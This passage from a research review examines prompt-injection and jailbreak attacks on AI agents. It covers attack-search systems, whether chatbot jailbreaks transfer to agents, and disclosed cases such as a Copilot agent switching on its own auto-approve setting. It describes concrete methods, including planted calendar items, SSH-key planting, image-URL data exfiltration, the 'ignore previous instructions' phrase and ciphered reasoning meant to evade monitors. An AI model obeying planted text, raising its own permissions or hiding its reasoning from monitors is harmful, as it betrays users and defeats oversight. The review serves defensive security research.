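- After a round of attacks, another model files each success under an existing strategy if it can. A known trick used on a new tool counts as the old strategy, so the library gains examples faster than it gains strategies.

The attacker model may still combine strategies or invent a new one, and PIMiner, unlike RedCodeAgent, learns from failures. If a strategy keeps failing where the library predicted success, the model that files strategies narrows the range of cases listed for it and records the conditions under which it fails.

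The 80% figure is therefore hard to interpret. The two leading strategies may have the most examples because they work best, or because PIMiner showed them to the attacker model most often. The choice of practice targets also matters, since 18 of the 29 fake user messages came from attacks on one small model, GPT-5-nano. Wang and colleagues take these counts of successes as a sign of how effective each strategy is, but establishing that also requires counts of attempts. A fairer test would show the attacker randomly chosen strategies and compare how often each worked.

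Success rates give a developer little reason to run such a test. When Wang and colleagues added the library to an older attack method, with Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the attacks, the success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 14% to 52%. Showing the attacker model three strategies instead of the full library lowered the success rate by 1.2 percentage points with one model and raised it by 7.5 with another. Success rates show almost no drawback to showing fewer strategies because they don't record which methods the attacker stopped trying.

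### How narrow the attackers become

Damianakis and Psounis compared *AutoPI*'s full search with Climbing the Hill, PIMiner and AutoDojo, which uses a language model to optimise attacks for each target. They labelled the techniques in each attacker's first successful attack on each AgentDojo scenario. The last column shows how much the techniques in two successful attacks typically differ, from 0 (all the same) to 1 (none in common).

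| Attacker | Most common techniques among its successes | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | Claims of authority in over 99%, and arguments from obligation in 95% | 0.33 |
| AutoDojo | Five techniques, each in at least 76% | 0.45 |
| PIMiner | Three techniques, in 93%, 74% and 72% | 0.60 |
| *AutoPI*, full search | None in more than 72% | 0.75 |

A technique that appears in nearly every successful attack didn't necessarily cause the success. Climbing the Hill's attacks have a median of 219 words, against 31 for those from *AutoPI*'s sweep of the taxonomy, so they have room for several techniques at once. *AutoPI*'s shorter attacks carry fewer labels, which by itself makes any two of them less likely to share one. But length can't explain the gap in scenario framing. *AutoPI* had 16 successes with it, Climbing the Hill and PIMiner had one each, and AutoDojo had none.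 The target was vulnerable to scenario framing, but the other attackers almost never exploited it.

*AutoPI* provides the clearest evidence that a starting text steers a search, because Damianakis and Psounis kept the target and the number of attempts the same. When the search started from AgentDojo's stock template and reworked it, 99% of successes kept at least one of the template's techniques. All 20 techniques that this search used successfully had appeared by attempt 100, and the next 429 attempts per scenario added none. The search that started from the taxonomy had 24 by attempt 100 and 31 by the end.

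The template was still the better choice for breaking as many scenarios as possible, but that advantage depended on how well it fit the benchmark. On IPI Arena, where the unchanged template had broken no scenarios, reworking it broke 12 of 41 and the full taxonomy search broke 14.

### What the benchmark fixes in advance

Even an attacker that uses every technique in a taxonomy can explore only what the benchmark leaves open. AgentDojo pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal in each test and determines where the attacker's text can appear. PIMiner receives all of this information before it writes an attack, and each attack must include the goal's exact details, such as the recipient of a message.

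Suppose an agent reads outside text in five places, and an attacker might want any of ten things from it. That makes 50 combinations of entry point and goal. A tester who writes 10,000 attacks for one combination leaves the other 49 untested. The tester could report many techniques without having checked, for example, whether an instruction hidden in a calendar entry can make the agent delete files.

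OpenAI's training setup for GPT-Red has the same limit. Before each attack, the setup picks an entry point, usually a tool result, and a goal, such as sending a password-like key to an outside address. GPT-Red may change only one tool result or a small set of files that an outsider could plausibly control. This restriction is sensible because it stops GPT-Red from earning rewards by editing parts of the system that no real attacker could reach. But with the entry point and goal already chosen, GPT-Red gets no practice in deciding which part of an agent is worth attacking or what harm to aim for.

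GPT-Red beat human red-teamers on scenarios from the competition behind IPI Arena, but Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it did not consider. The competition gave people fixed scenarios too. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the submissions into 27 strategies, and Damianakis and Psounis observe that nearly all of them describe how the text is written, as one would expect when participants can change little else. A tester who uses those strategies as a guide to attacking agents will find few ideas in them for changing anything but the wording.

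Some tests leave testers more room to explore. In the harder levels of LLMail-Inject, participants had to think about how to deliver an attack as well as how to word it. *ASPIRE* counts each combination of consequence, method and environment as a separate vulnerability, so a search earns credit for finding a new kind of harm even when it uses a known method. The paper argues that testing agents requires attention to their environments, not just better prompts.

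### Do people get stuck in the same way?

There is much less evidence on human testers. None of the studies above compares people who have read an attack library with people who haven't, so any claim that libraries narrow human testing of agents rests on indirect evidence.

More than half of the submissions to the LLMail-Inject competition repeated an earlier text. Teams may not have copied one another, because each had good reason to send the same email to several combinations of model and defence. The organisers presumably expected some reuse of successful attacks, since they added a blocklist against it in the second phase.

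In the competition behind IPI Arena, by contrast, participants seldom used fake reasoning steps, the strategy that succeeded most often. This suggests they weren't converging on what worked best, though they may not have known how well it was working for others. The unreleased records of Agent Red Teaming could show how quickly a winning attack spreads among participants.

Experiments in other fields suggest that examples may narrow people's thinking. In *Design Fixation* (1991), David Jansson and Steven Smith gave engineers and engineering students design problems and showed some of them a flawed example. Those who saw it copied more of its features, including some that the instructions had ruled out. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2008), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave expert chess players a position with a familiar way to win and a quicker, less familiar one.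 Players who had spotted the familiar solution said they were looking for a better one, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the familiar solution.

A tester who has just read fifty fake system messages may get stuck in a similar way. But unlike someone solving a chess problem, the tester gets a response after each attempt and can see when a familiar idea isn't working, and a colleague may suggest something else. Bug bounties also give testers a reason to avoid well-known attacks, because they usually pay only the first person to report a flaw.

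Tool defaults influence testers more directly, because they affect even those who never read the library. For example, garak's agent probe is off by default. A tester who accepts that setting runs the attacks the tool's developers chose, most of which were written for chatbots.

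## Do jailbreaks written for chatbots work on agents?

Some chatbot jailbreaks work well on agents, while others do worse than asking directly. A jailbreak helps only to overcome the agent's refusal, and an agent that has agreed to a harmful task still has to complete it, often over several steps.

Nearly all the evidence concerns misuse, where the user is the attacker. It reveals much less about planted instructions.

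### Agents often comply without a jailbreak

In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested browser agents with BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks, each with a chat version. For example, the chat version might ask for an email that persuades someone to reveal their social security number, while the browser version also asks the agent to send it.

With no jailbreak, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, attempted 12% of the tasks as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. Kumar and colleagues then tried four kinds of attack on the tasks it still refused. The study's figure of 100% counts every task that GPT-4o attempted after either the plain request or at least one of the attacks.

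Most of the rise from 12% to 100% therefore came without a jailbreak. The best stored text, a prefix telling the agent that it was in a sandbox and could do anything, brought the total to 94%. A tester who used the prefix from the start might credit it with all 94 tasks, even though 74 of them needed only a plain request.

The effect varied a lot between models. The GPT-4 Turbo agent attempted 67% of the tasks on a plain request, but the Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 agents attempted only 11% and 10%.

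Kumar and colleagues tested two simple explanations for the gap. Putting a web page of about 25,000 tokens before the chat request raised compliance only for Gemini 1.5, and giving the models tools made little difference. They suspect developers had not trained the models to refuse harmful tasks in agent settings, but they did not test this.

In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a more specific cause in coding agents. They sent plain requests for malicious programs to seven models, first alone and then inside OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. In the logs, a model refused at first, and the agent software automatically told it to continue. The model then recast the request as an educational demo and gradually built it into a full program. With a chatbot, a refusal usually ends the exchange unless the user pushes back.

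Six of the seven models produced harmful code more often inside the agent. Saha and colleagues report an average increase by a factor of 1.6, the mean of the seven models' ratios. The average success rate rose from 31% to 45%, a factor of about 1.4.

The exception was GPT-4.1, whose score fell from 34% to 15%. It still agreed to about 35% of the requests, but it often stopped to ask a clarifying question. The test was automated and nobody answered, so in those cases GPT-4.1 wrote no code. The lower score is therefore poor evidence that the agent was safer.

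*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports a similar gap found by Chiang and colleagues. Their web agent did not refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although the same model refused all of them when used on its own.

### Jailbreaks that carried over

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that chatbot jailbreaks can work on agents. It contains 110 malicious tasks, such as finding a forger and ordering a fake passport, expanded into 440 variants. Each task requires two to eight simulated tools and has its own checks, such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and emailed the right address. The harm score is the average share of a task's checks that the agent passes.

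The researchers took a jailbreak template written for chatbots, edited it slightly to mention tool calls, and tuned it mainly on one task. They then tried it once on each task in the test set.

| Model | Harm score, plain request | Refusals, plain request | Harm score, template | Refusals, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.5% | 56.1% | 3.5% |
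| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0.0% |

The template helped most with the models that refused most often without it. Mistral Large 2 hardly refused anything even without the template, and its score fell slightly with it.

The template also had little effect on how well the agents did the tasks. On the tasks it didn't refuse, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% with the template, compared with 82% on harmless versions of the tasks. GPT-4o scored 84.2% with the template and 89.9% on the harmless versions.

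But the result depended on the agent's system prompt. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added an instruction to refuse harmful requests, GPT-4o's score with the template fell from 72.7% to 9.5%. With the same instruction but no template, it scored 16.6%, so the template made the attack less effective. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, scored 29.4% with the template and 4.6% without it. A jailbreak that works on a bare model may therefore fail on a product with a stricter system prompt.

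Kumar and colleagues' results also show how much a jailbreak's success depends on the level of reuse. They used three fixed texts: the sandbox prefix and two character strings that earlier researchers had optimised to jailbreak other models. They also rewrote the tasks by hand. There were 100 tasks, so each percentage point equals one task.

| Agent's model | Tasks not attempted on a plain request | Of these, broken by the best fixed text | Of these, broken by human rewrites |
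|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 20 | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 15 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 90 | 13 | 63 |
| o1-preview | 87 | 8 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 89 | 3 | 29 |

Pasting in an existing jailbreak worked well on GPT-4o and poorly on the other models, while rewriting the request worked on all of them to some degree. The comparison somewhat favors rewriting, since people could tailor each rewrite to its task and the researchers tried only one fixed text of each kind. It also covers only agents, so it doesn't show whether the fixed texts did badly against Claude 3 Opus because they don't transfer to agents or because they would have failed on that model in a chat too.

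A jailbreak can be as simple as rewording the request. Some of Saha and colleagues' requests named the attack they wanted, while others described what the program should do without using suspicious words. The GPT-4.1 agent produced harmful code for 15% of the requests that named the attack and 49% of those that described it. For o1, the figures were 19% and 65%. Unlike a long role-play story, this rewording leaves the task as clear as before.

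### Jailbreaks that made the attack worse

Guo and colleagues ran several well-known jailbreak methods against coding agents to compare them with their own attacker, RedCodeAgent. Their main target was OpenCodeInterpreter, an agent built on a small model with 6.7 billion parameters. In 810 test cases, the user asked the agent to run risky code, such as code that deletes a protected file. A script then checked whether the harm had occurred.

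Of the five methods, GCG and AmpleGCG add a string of odd characters to the request, and Advprompter adds a suffix written by a trained model. AutoDAN wraps the request in a role-play story, and FlipAttack reverses the order of the request's words. In the table, the third column covers attempts that were neither refused nor successful, and the last column is the success rate among attempts that the agent didn't refuse.

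| Attack | Refused | Not refused, but failed | Succeeded | Success when not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 14.7% | 29.8% | 55.5% | 65% |
| GCG | 12.8% | 32.5% | 54.7% | 63% |
| Advprompter | 14.6% | 39.0% | 46.4% | 54% |
| AmpleGCG | 32.6% | 26.3% | 41.1% | 61% |
| FlipAttack | 19.6% | 42.4% | 38.0% | 47% |
| AutoDAN | 27.7% | 43.1% | 29.3% | 40% |

None of the five jailbreaks worked better than the plain request. Guo and colleagues explain that the agent must not only accept the request but also write and run code that does what the attacker intended. Advprompter's results fit this explanation well, since refusals were unchanged but failures rose by nine percentage points.

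However, that explanation doesn't fully account for the AmpleGCG and AutoDAN results. AmpleGCG did worse because refusals more than doubled, and AutoDAN increased refusals and failures by about the same amount. In one case, the agent refused an AutoDAN prompt because it judged the role-play story unrelated to programming. An odd-looking prompt can therefore lead an agent to refuse a request it would have accepted in plain form.

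The results differed for 160 requests to write malware, 90% of which the same agent refused when they were worded plainly. GCG raised the success rate from 9.4% to 35.6%, Advprompter to 28.8% and AmpleGCG to 19.4%. AutoDAN and FlipAttack again did worse than the plain requests.

GCG's gain may overstate how well old jailbreaks transfer. Guo and colleagues tuned its strings on a DeepSeek coding model of the same size and family as the agent's model. They also scored malware generation more leniently than risky execution, since GPT-4o judged the malware, and incomplete code counted as a success.

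On a second agent, which refused only 34% of the malware requests, all five methods lowered the success rate below the plain request's 65.6%. In the risky-execution cases on the same agent, two of the methods succeeded slightly more often than the plain request, at 59.8% and 57.5% compared with 56.7%.

A jailbreak method that lowers the average success rate can still succeed on some cases where the plain request fails. Against OpenCodeInterpreter, the plain request alone succeeded on about 55% of the risky-execution cases, while at least one of the plain request and four jailbreak methods (GCG, AmpleGCG, Advprompter and AutoDAN) succeeded on 69%.

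RedCodeAgent exploits this by trying the plain request first and using a jailbreak only if that fails. With GCG as its only tool, it reached an attack success rate of 65.7%, versus 54.7% when Guo and colleagues applied GCG to every case. Some of the difference comes from its extra attempts and its own rephrasing, but the result still supports using jailbreaks only on requests the agent has refused.

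### Why agreement is not enough

Saha and colleagues measured how many attacks fail after an agent agrees to help but before it produces a working program. They gave agents an empty folder, a malicious file with a gap to fill, or a malicious project of several files with one function missing. The table shows averages over six or seven models. Each column counts only attacks that also passed the earlier stages.

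| Starting point | Agreed | Wrote harmful code | Code had no syntax errors | Code ran to completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty folder | 61% | 58% | 52% | 27% |
| One file | 78% | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| Several files | 84% | 74% | 60% | 31% |

Agents agreed more often when given one file than when given an empty folder, but almost none of the single-file programs ran. In about half of the single-file trials, the agent failed at least once to replace the placeholder for the missing code. Other programs lacked an entry point or relied on missing components. A tester who measured only agreement would rank the single file as more dangerous than the empty folder, but running the code would reverse that ranking.

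A jailbreak can cause similar failures by obscuring the task. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on jailbreaking agents, notes that attacks that split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces may omit information needed to complete it. Guo and colleagues ran a small test with 30 database attacks, in which GCG reduced refusals from two to zero, but the number of successful attacks fell from 15 to nine.

Differences in scoring help explain why the studies seem to disagree. Kumar and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent attempted the task, even if the attempt didn't cause the intended harm. A jailbreak that stopped the agent from refusing but left it unable to do the task properly could therefore score well on their test, but it would score poorly on Guo and colleagues' risky-execution cases, where a script checked for the actual damage.

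Searching the agent's replies for an apology is even less reliable. Kumar and colleagues found agents that repeatedly said they couldn't help and then took the harmful action anyway. This method works tolerably for chatbots, but it would count those runs as refusals.

### How much ability a jailbreak costs

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse a model performs when a request is wrapped in a jailbreak. Their main result is that strong models lose little. Across 28 jailbreaks and five sets of biology questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost only 7.7%.

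Jailbreaks lowered scores much more in a smaller test with an agent. The test used a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals, so a lower score would mainly reflect interference from the jailbreak. The agent worked through open-ended biology tasks, 30 for each jailbreak, by calling tools and delegating to other agents. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks cut that score by 40% on average, to about 35%, whereas the same model lost 8–15% on the question sets.

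Losses varied widely around the average, from 1.7% for a simple letter-shifting cipher to 60.7% for Morse code. The largest loss, 75.6%, came from a jailbreak that used no cipher and placed the request at the end of a long series of harmless examples.

Success in chat can be a poor predictor of success on an agent, as Boundary Point Jailbreaking shows. This automated method searches for text that gets past the filters around a model. It evaded Anthropic's filters on 92–100% of a set of harmful biology prompts and reduced Opus 4.6's score on the question sets by only 2%. It reduced performance much more in the agent test. Zhu and colleagues think the jailbreak's opening text overrode the task's instructions, and they expect that a real attacker would adapt it.

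The researchers call the agent results preliminary, with good reason. When they encoded only the first request, the agent decoded it and did the rest of the work in plain language, which a monitor could have read. So they told it to keep thinking and writing in cipher, and to pass the cipher on to its helpers. The agent did so in only 28–77% of its turns, depending on the cipher. For the five ciphers, the loss therefore measures partly successful attempts to work in cipher throughout, which is much harder than reading one coded message.

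The 40% loss also conflicts with *AgentHarm*, where agents worked almost as well with the jailbreak as without it. Differences between the tests probably explain this. The *AgentHarm* template was in plain language and already adapted to tool calls, and its tasks used only about 3.5 tools on average. Zhu and colleagues' tasks were more open-ended. On their question sets, jailbreaks that added more text caused larger losses, and the loss was nearly twice as large on the set that demanded the most reasoning as on the set that demanded the least.

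### When a jailbreak is worth using

The conflicting results largely make sense once refusal and ability are treated separately. Let r be the share of plain requests an agent refuses and c the share of the remaining tasks it completes. Then:

success with a plain request = (1 − r) × c

Suppose a jailbreak removes every refusal but costs a fraction d of the agent's ability to complete tasks:

success with the jailbreak = c × (1 − d)

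The jailbreak raises the success rate only if d, the share of its ability that the agent loses, is smaller than r, the share of requests the agent was refusing. This assumes that the refused tasks are no harder to complete than the others.

Guo and colleagues' two sets of tasks show the difference this makes. The last column combines their figures with a hypothetical jailbreak that removes all refusals and reduces the agent's ability by 40%.

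| Task | Refused (r) | Completed when not refused (c) | Success, plain request | Success, hypothetical jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run risky code | 14.7% | 65% | 55.5% | 39% |
| Write malware | 90% | 94% | 9.4% | 56% |

Using the same jailbreak would be a mistake on the first task but would help greatly on the second. Real jailbreaks remove only some refusals, so they can do even less damage to the agent's work.

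A chatbot jailbreak is most likely to help when the agent refuses most plain requests, the task is short, and the jailbreak leaves the details of the task easy to read. All three conditions held when *AgentHarm* tested its template on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A jailbreak is likely to backfire when the agent already accepts most requests and the main difficulty is completing the task correctly, especially if the jailbreak encodes or scrambles the request or presents it as fiction.

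### Planted instructions are a separate question

The main comparisons in BrowserART, *AgentHarm* and the studies by Saha and colleagues and Guo and colleagues all have a malicious user. Saha and colleagues' setup resembles an indirect injection because the agent read malicious code from files, but the attacker was also the user who asked the agent to finish the code.

Guo and colleagues tried an old injection trick, text that declares the first task complete and tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions, but they put it in the user's own message. It lowered refusals from 18.5% to 13.5%, while the success rate barely changed, from 54.4% to 53.3%. The test provides no evidence of how the agent would respond to the same words in a web page.

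The attacker's main problem with a planted instruction is often getting the agent to treat it as an instruction. In the Slack example, the planted text is a sentence in an article. Sending Alice a link looks like a normal thing for an assistant to do, so the agent may have no safety objection for a jailbreak to remove. A long argument for ignoring safety rules wouldn't obviously help the attacker, and it could make the text easier for a filter to spot.

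Some techniques can work as both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Telling the agent that it is in a simulation is a familiar chatbot jailbreak, and Damianakis and Psounis found that the same framing could work in planted text. In Microsoft's space-pirate demonstration, a jailbreak also worked as an injection. If the attacker wants something the model would refuse even from its user, the planted text may have to overcome that refusal as well as get the model to follow instructions that didn't come from the user.

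An injection can also fail even when the agent agrees to follow it. *Comment and Control* (2026), a paper on hijacking automated agent workflows, notes that the agent's actions also have to run within the limits of its tools. An instruction to reveal a password may fail because the agent can't run the required command, or because the command can read only a cleaned-up copy of the system's settings. The paper's method therefore checks which tools work, and under what restrictions, when building an attack, but a stored text written for another agent doesn't have that information.

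### Do the results apply to newer agents?

Most of the agents in these studies are old. BrowserART and *AgentHarm* tested models from 2024, and Guo and colleagues' main target was small even for 2024. Saha and colleagues mostly used models from 2024 and early 2025, but they also ran OpenAI's Codex agent with one later model, GPT-5.1-codex-mini. That agent agreed to 23% of the requests that named an attack and 56% of those that only described one. Those requests contained no jailbreak, so the results show that refusals were still weak in a newer agent, but not whether old jailbreaks would have weakened them further.

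Zhu and colleagues tested a version of a 2026 model that doesn't refuse. Their agent result is evidence about how jailbreaks affect a recent model's work, but it doesn't measure how often jailbreaks would get past the refusals of the version customers use.

Jailbreaks could become more useful to attackers for two reasons. If developers have since trained models to refuse harmful tasks in agent settings, models will refuse more plain requests, leaving more refusals for a jailbreak to remove. Stronger models also lost less ability on Zhu and colleagues' question sets, and the same may be true of longer tasks. But newer models may resist old jailbreaks altogether, as Claude 3 Opus mostly did in 2024.

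A tester can check whether a chatbot jailbreak works on a particular agent by running three versions of each task: the plain harmful request, the same request with the jailbreak, and a harmless task of similar difficulty with the jailbreak. Comparing the first two shows whether the jailbreak helps. If it doesn't, and the agent also fails the harmless task, the jailbreak probably confused the agent, which may not have resisted it.

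## Which agent failures do known attack prompts miss?

Known attack prompts tend to miss failures that depend on where the attack text enters, what the user has asked for and what the agent's tools can do. They also miss failures with no attacker, in which an agent oversteps its instructions while trying to finish an ordinary task.

The paper on *ASPIRE*, Google's automated attacker from October 2026, treats a weakness as a path rather than a piece of text. The path starts when outside content enters through one tool and the agent reads it. The content changes the agent's plan, which leads to a harmful action or a change in something the agent stores.

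### A weakness as a path

One of the paper's examples starts in a calendar:

1. An attacker puts a fake action item in a calendar event.
2. The user asks the agent to review the schedule and handle any follow-ups.
3. The calendar tool returns the event, including the fake item.
4. The agent adds the item to its plan.
5. The agent sends an email that the user never wanted.

The attack works only if the agent opens the calendar event, adopts the fake item and sends the email, and the wording affects only some of these steps. Suppose a tester runs the same text 100 times with various user requests. The agent opens the event in 30 runs, adopts the fake item in 12 and sends the email in six, so the success rate is 6%. Rewriting the text wouldn't help in the 70 runs in which the agent never read it. If every request made the agent open the event, the same text would succeed about 20% of the time.

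### Where the missed failures are

Some failures depend on putting the attack text in an unusual place. In a simulated Slack workspace, *ASPIRE* put its text in the title of a channel with no messages. The agent took unverified email addresses from the title and invited their owners to join. A tester who plants payloads only in messages and web pages would miss this failure.

Other failures leave a lasting change. In a simulated GitHub account, the planted text presented an attacker's SSH key (a credential used in place of a password) as part of an automated build system. The agent registered the key, which gave the attacker lasting access to every private repository. Testers can catch this by inspecting the account afterwards. They are more likely to miss a false note in the agent's memory that does nothing until a later session, because they often run each attack in a fresh copy of the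 environment and stop when the task ends.

A chain of actions can also do harm when each action looks routine. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that sends a coding agent six requests, each for an ordinary edit to a configuration file. Together, the edits remove the security scan from the project's release process. The attacker is the user, so this is misuse rather than injection, but planted text could exploit the same weakness. The same six requests may fail on a project with different files even if the agent still has the weakness.

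Finally, a test may not check for the harm that occurs. If a benchmark checks whether an attack makes the agent email a link to Alice, and the agent instead saves the link in a folder Alice uses, the benchmark will probably record the attack as failed.

*ASPIRE* draws up its own list of harms from what the agent's tools can change. Across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, its successful attacks caused 43 kinds of harm using only six injection methods. The choice of attacker model affected the range of harms much more than the range of methods. When Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote the attacks, two randomly chosen vulnerabilities involved different kinds of harm about 74% of the time, compared with 48% for the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The rates at which they involved different methods were almost the same, at 67% and 66%, so a tester who measured only the variety of methods would have missed the difference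 in harms.

### How *ASPIRE* searches for paths

Before attacking, *ASPIRE* reads the descriptions of the agent's role, tools and data sources. It notes where outsiders could leave text, which tools would read that text, and which tools could then send, delete or change something. It combines these into a behavior graph, a map of the possible paths.

Each test begins as a hypothesis that combines a consequence, a method and an environment. For example, a fake action item (method) in a calendar event (environment) might make the agent send an unauthorised email (consequence). A separate model then writes the planted text and an innocent user request that should lead the agent to it.

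After the run, fixed rules check whether the harm occurred, such as whether the agent called the right tool and the email went out. A language model helps judge unclear cases and identifies where failed attacks stopped. A test counts as a success only if the record of the run also links the harm to the planted text.

The system records the results on the map. In the paper's illustration, the agent read the calendar text in four out of four tests and sent the email in two. A confirmation step blocked another route, and a route into the agent's memory remained untested. What the system tries next depends on where the attack stopped:

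| What happened | What *ASPIRE* changes next |
|---|---|
| The agent never read the text | The user's request or the route to the text |
| The agent read the text but ignored it | How the user's request frames the task |
| The agent planned the action but didn't take it | How the attack presents permission to act |
| The agent refused repeatedly | The place where the text appears |

An attacker that can change only the planted text can't change the user's request or move the text elsewhere. It could make only one of these repairs in full, the one concerning permission. It could also make part of another, since it might rewrite a text that the agent ignored.

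A full run has eight rounds of up to 16 tests, or 128 tests at most. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as both attacker and target, finding each vulnerability cost about $0.51 on AgentDojo and $2.00 on AgentDyn.

### The main comparison

*ASPIRE* compares its attacker with three others. AgentXploit repeatedly rewrites injections based on their results. VeriGrey does the same but also tracks which tools the agent called. The third is a general-purpose AI agent that probes the target and revises its attacks without a map. The table gives the share of tests in which the attack succeeded, with Gemini 3.7 Flash running both the attacker and the target.

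| Attacker | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| *ASPIRE* | 52.4% | 37.8% |
| VeriGrey | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| AgentXploit | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| General-purpose agent | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| *ASPIRE* without its map | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The target in these tests planned and acted in a single loop. On a second design, in which one component plans and another carries out the plan, *ASPIRE* scored 54.1% and 44.6%, while competing methods stayed below 1%. Its AgentDojo score was lower with other attacker models, at 16–27% depending on the model and the target's design. Adding one of three defences to the original target lowered *ASPIRE*'s AgentDojo score only to 42–51%.

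On AgentDojo, *ASPIRE* found attacks that misused 25 of the 27 tools that can change something, but on AgentDyn it found them for only 27 of 63. The paper attributes the gap to AgentDyn's longer tasks, in which the agent must complete several steps before it can use some of the tools. The other 36 AgentDyn tools may be safe, or the search may have failed to reach them.

### Is the comparison fair?

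The rates of 52.4% and 0.7% measure different things, because *ASPIRE* chose its own goals, entry points and user requests, while the other methods rewrote attacks for the benchmark's fixed tasks.

Suppose an attacker can get an agent to take only five of 50 possible harmful actions. If its goals are assigned at random, the attacker can succeed at most 10% of the time, however good its prompts are, but if it chooses its own goals, it can focus on those five and report a much higher success rate against the same agent.

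The user's request also matters. In the calendar example, the user asks the agent to handle follow-ups, so an agent that acts on a listed follow-up is partly doing what it was told. Real users make such requests, so the weakness is worth finding. But exploiting it is probably easier than diverting an agent asked only to summarise an article.

The rival methods did much better against an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which served as both attacker and target. Under a slightly different measure of success, VeriGrey reached 67.8% on AgentDojo and 67.5% on AgentDyn, and a simpler attacker from the VeriGrey paper reached 49.6% and 44.1%. These methods can work, so their near-zero scores show only that they failed against one newer model in those fixed scenarios.

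The score of zero without the map is also hard to interpret. The map clearly matters to this system, because a version that kept it but replaced the two specialised planners with one general model still scored 34.7% on AgentDojo. But the published instructions for one of the planners require every proposed test to name a path on the map, so removing the map may have disabled the rest of the system. If so, the zero isn't evidence that a different attacker would need a map.

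The paper does not report two experiments that would make the comparison fairer. One would restrict *ASPIRE* to AgentDojo's original goals and user requests. The other would give VeriGrey the goals, entry points and requests that worked for *ASPIRE* and let it rewrite only the text.

Agents that almost never failed in the fixed scenarios showed 96 distinct vulnerabilities when the attacker could choose the goal, the entry point and the user's request. A developer who relied on the fixed tests would have missed them.

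### Rewriting the text still works on other agents

Other attackers from 2026 succeed in many fixed scenarios by changing only the text. *AutoPI* did this by reworking AgentDojo's stock template, though it made hundreds of attempts at each scenario.

Mao and colleagues provide a stricter test, because their attacker, AHA, gets one attempt per scenario. AHA first practises on separate scenarios and records why each attack worked, under what condition, and what evidence would disprove the explanation. It then uses these explanations to write new attacks. For indirect injections, the user's task and the entry point stay fixed.

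The targets were two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each tested with three open-weight models from other companies. The table compares AHA with the benchmarks' published attack texts by the average share of scenarios in which each succeeded. DTap, the other benchmark, covers business, medical and file systems, and includes both direct attacks by the user and indirect ones.

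| Benchmark and attack | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, published texts | 10.7% | 5.4% |
| AgentDyn, AHA | 25.0% | 20.2% |
| DTap, published texts | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| DTap, AHA | 47.6% | 36.7% |

On AgentDyn, changing the text but not the path more than doubled the success rate. *ASPIRE* reports zero success for its rivals on the same benchmark. The two results are compatible because the models and attackers differed, but the higher rate shows that *ASPIRE*'s zeros don't apply to agents in general. AgentDyn's test set had only 56 scenarios, and results varied widely by model. In Codex, AHA succeeded in 41% of scenarios with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 9% with Kimi K2.6.

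Newer closed models may also be vulnerable in fixed scenarios. Damianakis and Psounis mention preliminary tests in which their attacker knew the user's task and refined AgentDojo's injections against models including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They report that the attacker broke a high share of tasks at least once, but give no figure.

### What went wrong in thirteen disclosed attacks

Disclosed attacks on real products provide a check on the benchmarks. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis classified the wording of thirteen attacks made public between 2024 and 2026 and found most of it fairly ordinary. Every attack manipulated the instruction itself, and five also faked the source of the text. Leaving aside documented variants, no other class of wording appeared in more than two attacks, and none needed more than three classes.

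Many of the attacks worked because of how they were delivered. Some attackers hid instructions in HTML comments, which a person viewing the page doesn't see but an agent reading its source does. Others had the agent write a link to an image, with private data in the image's web address. When the user's application tried to load the image, it sent the data to the attacker. Damianakis and Psounis count both as delivery, although the image trick is a way to get data out rather than a way to get instructions in.

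In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger disclosed a flaw of this kind in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The attack placed a plain instruction in a source-code comment. Copilot followed it and switched on a setting, nicknamed "YOLO mode", that let it act without asking the user, so it could then run the attacker's commands on the developer's computer. The attack combined an easily overlooked channel with a change to the agent's own permissions, and pasting the same instruction into a chatbot would reveal neither.

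Not every case had such plain wording. The EchoLeak attacker phrased the email to get past a classifier and gave the assistant a pretext for complying. Damianakis and Psounis warn that the set of cases is small and weighted towards systems with tools. The cases show that ordinary wording can be enough to attack a real product, but not how often delivery is the main problem.

### Known wording in new places

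The disclosed attacks also give a reason to use attack libraries. If ordinary wording is often enough for an attack to work, a library probably already contains something close to it, and a tester can find new faults by putting that text where nobody has tried it.

Damianakis and Psounis similarly describe some of the newest attacks as familiar constructions delivered through new channels. Attackers now plant text in the descriptions of tools that agents connect to, in memories that last between sessions, and in messages that one agent sends another. The results from *ASPIRE* are consistent with this view, since all 96 vulnerabilities came from the same six methods.

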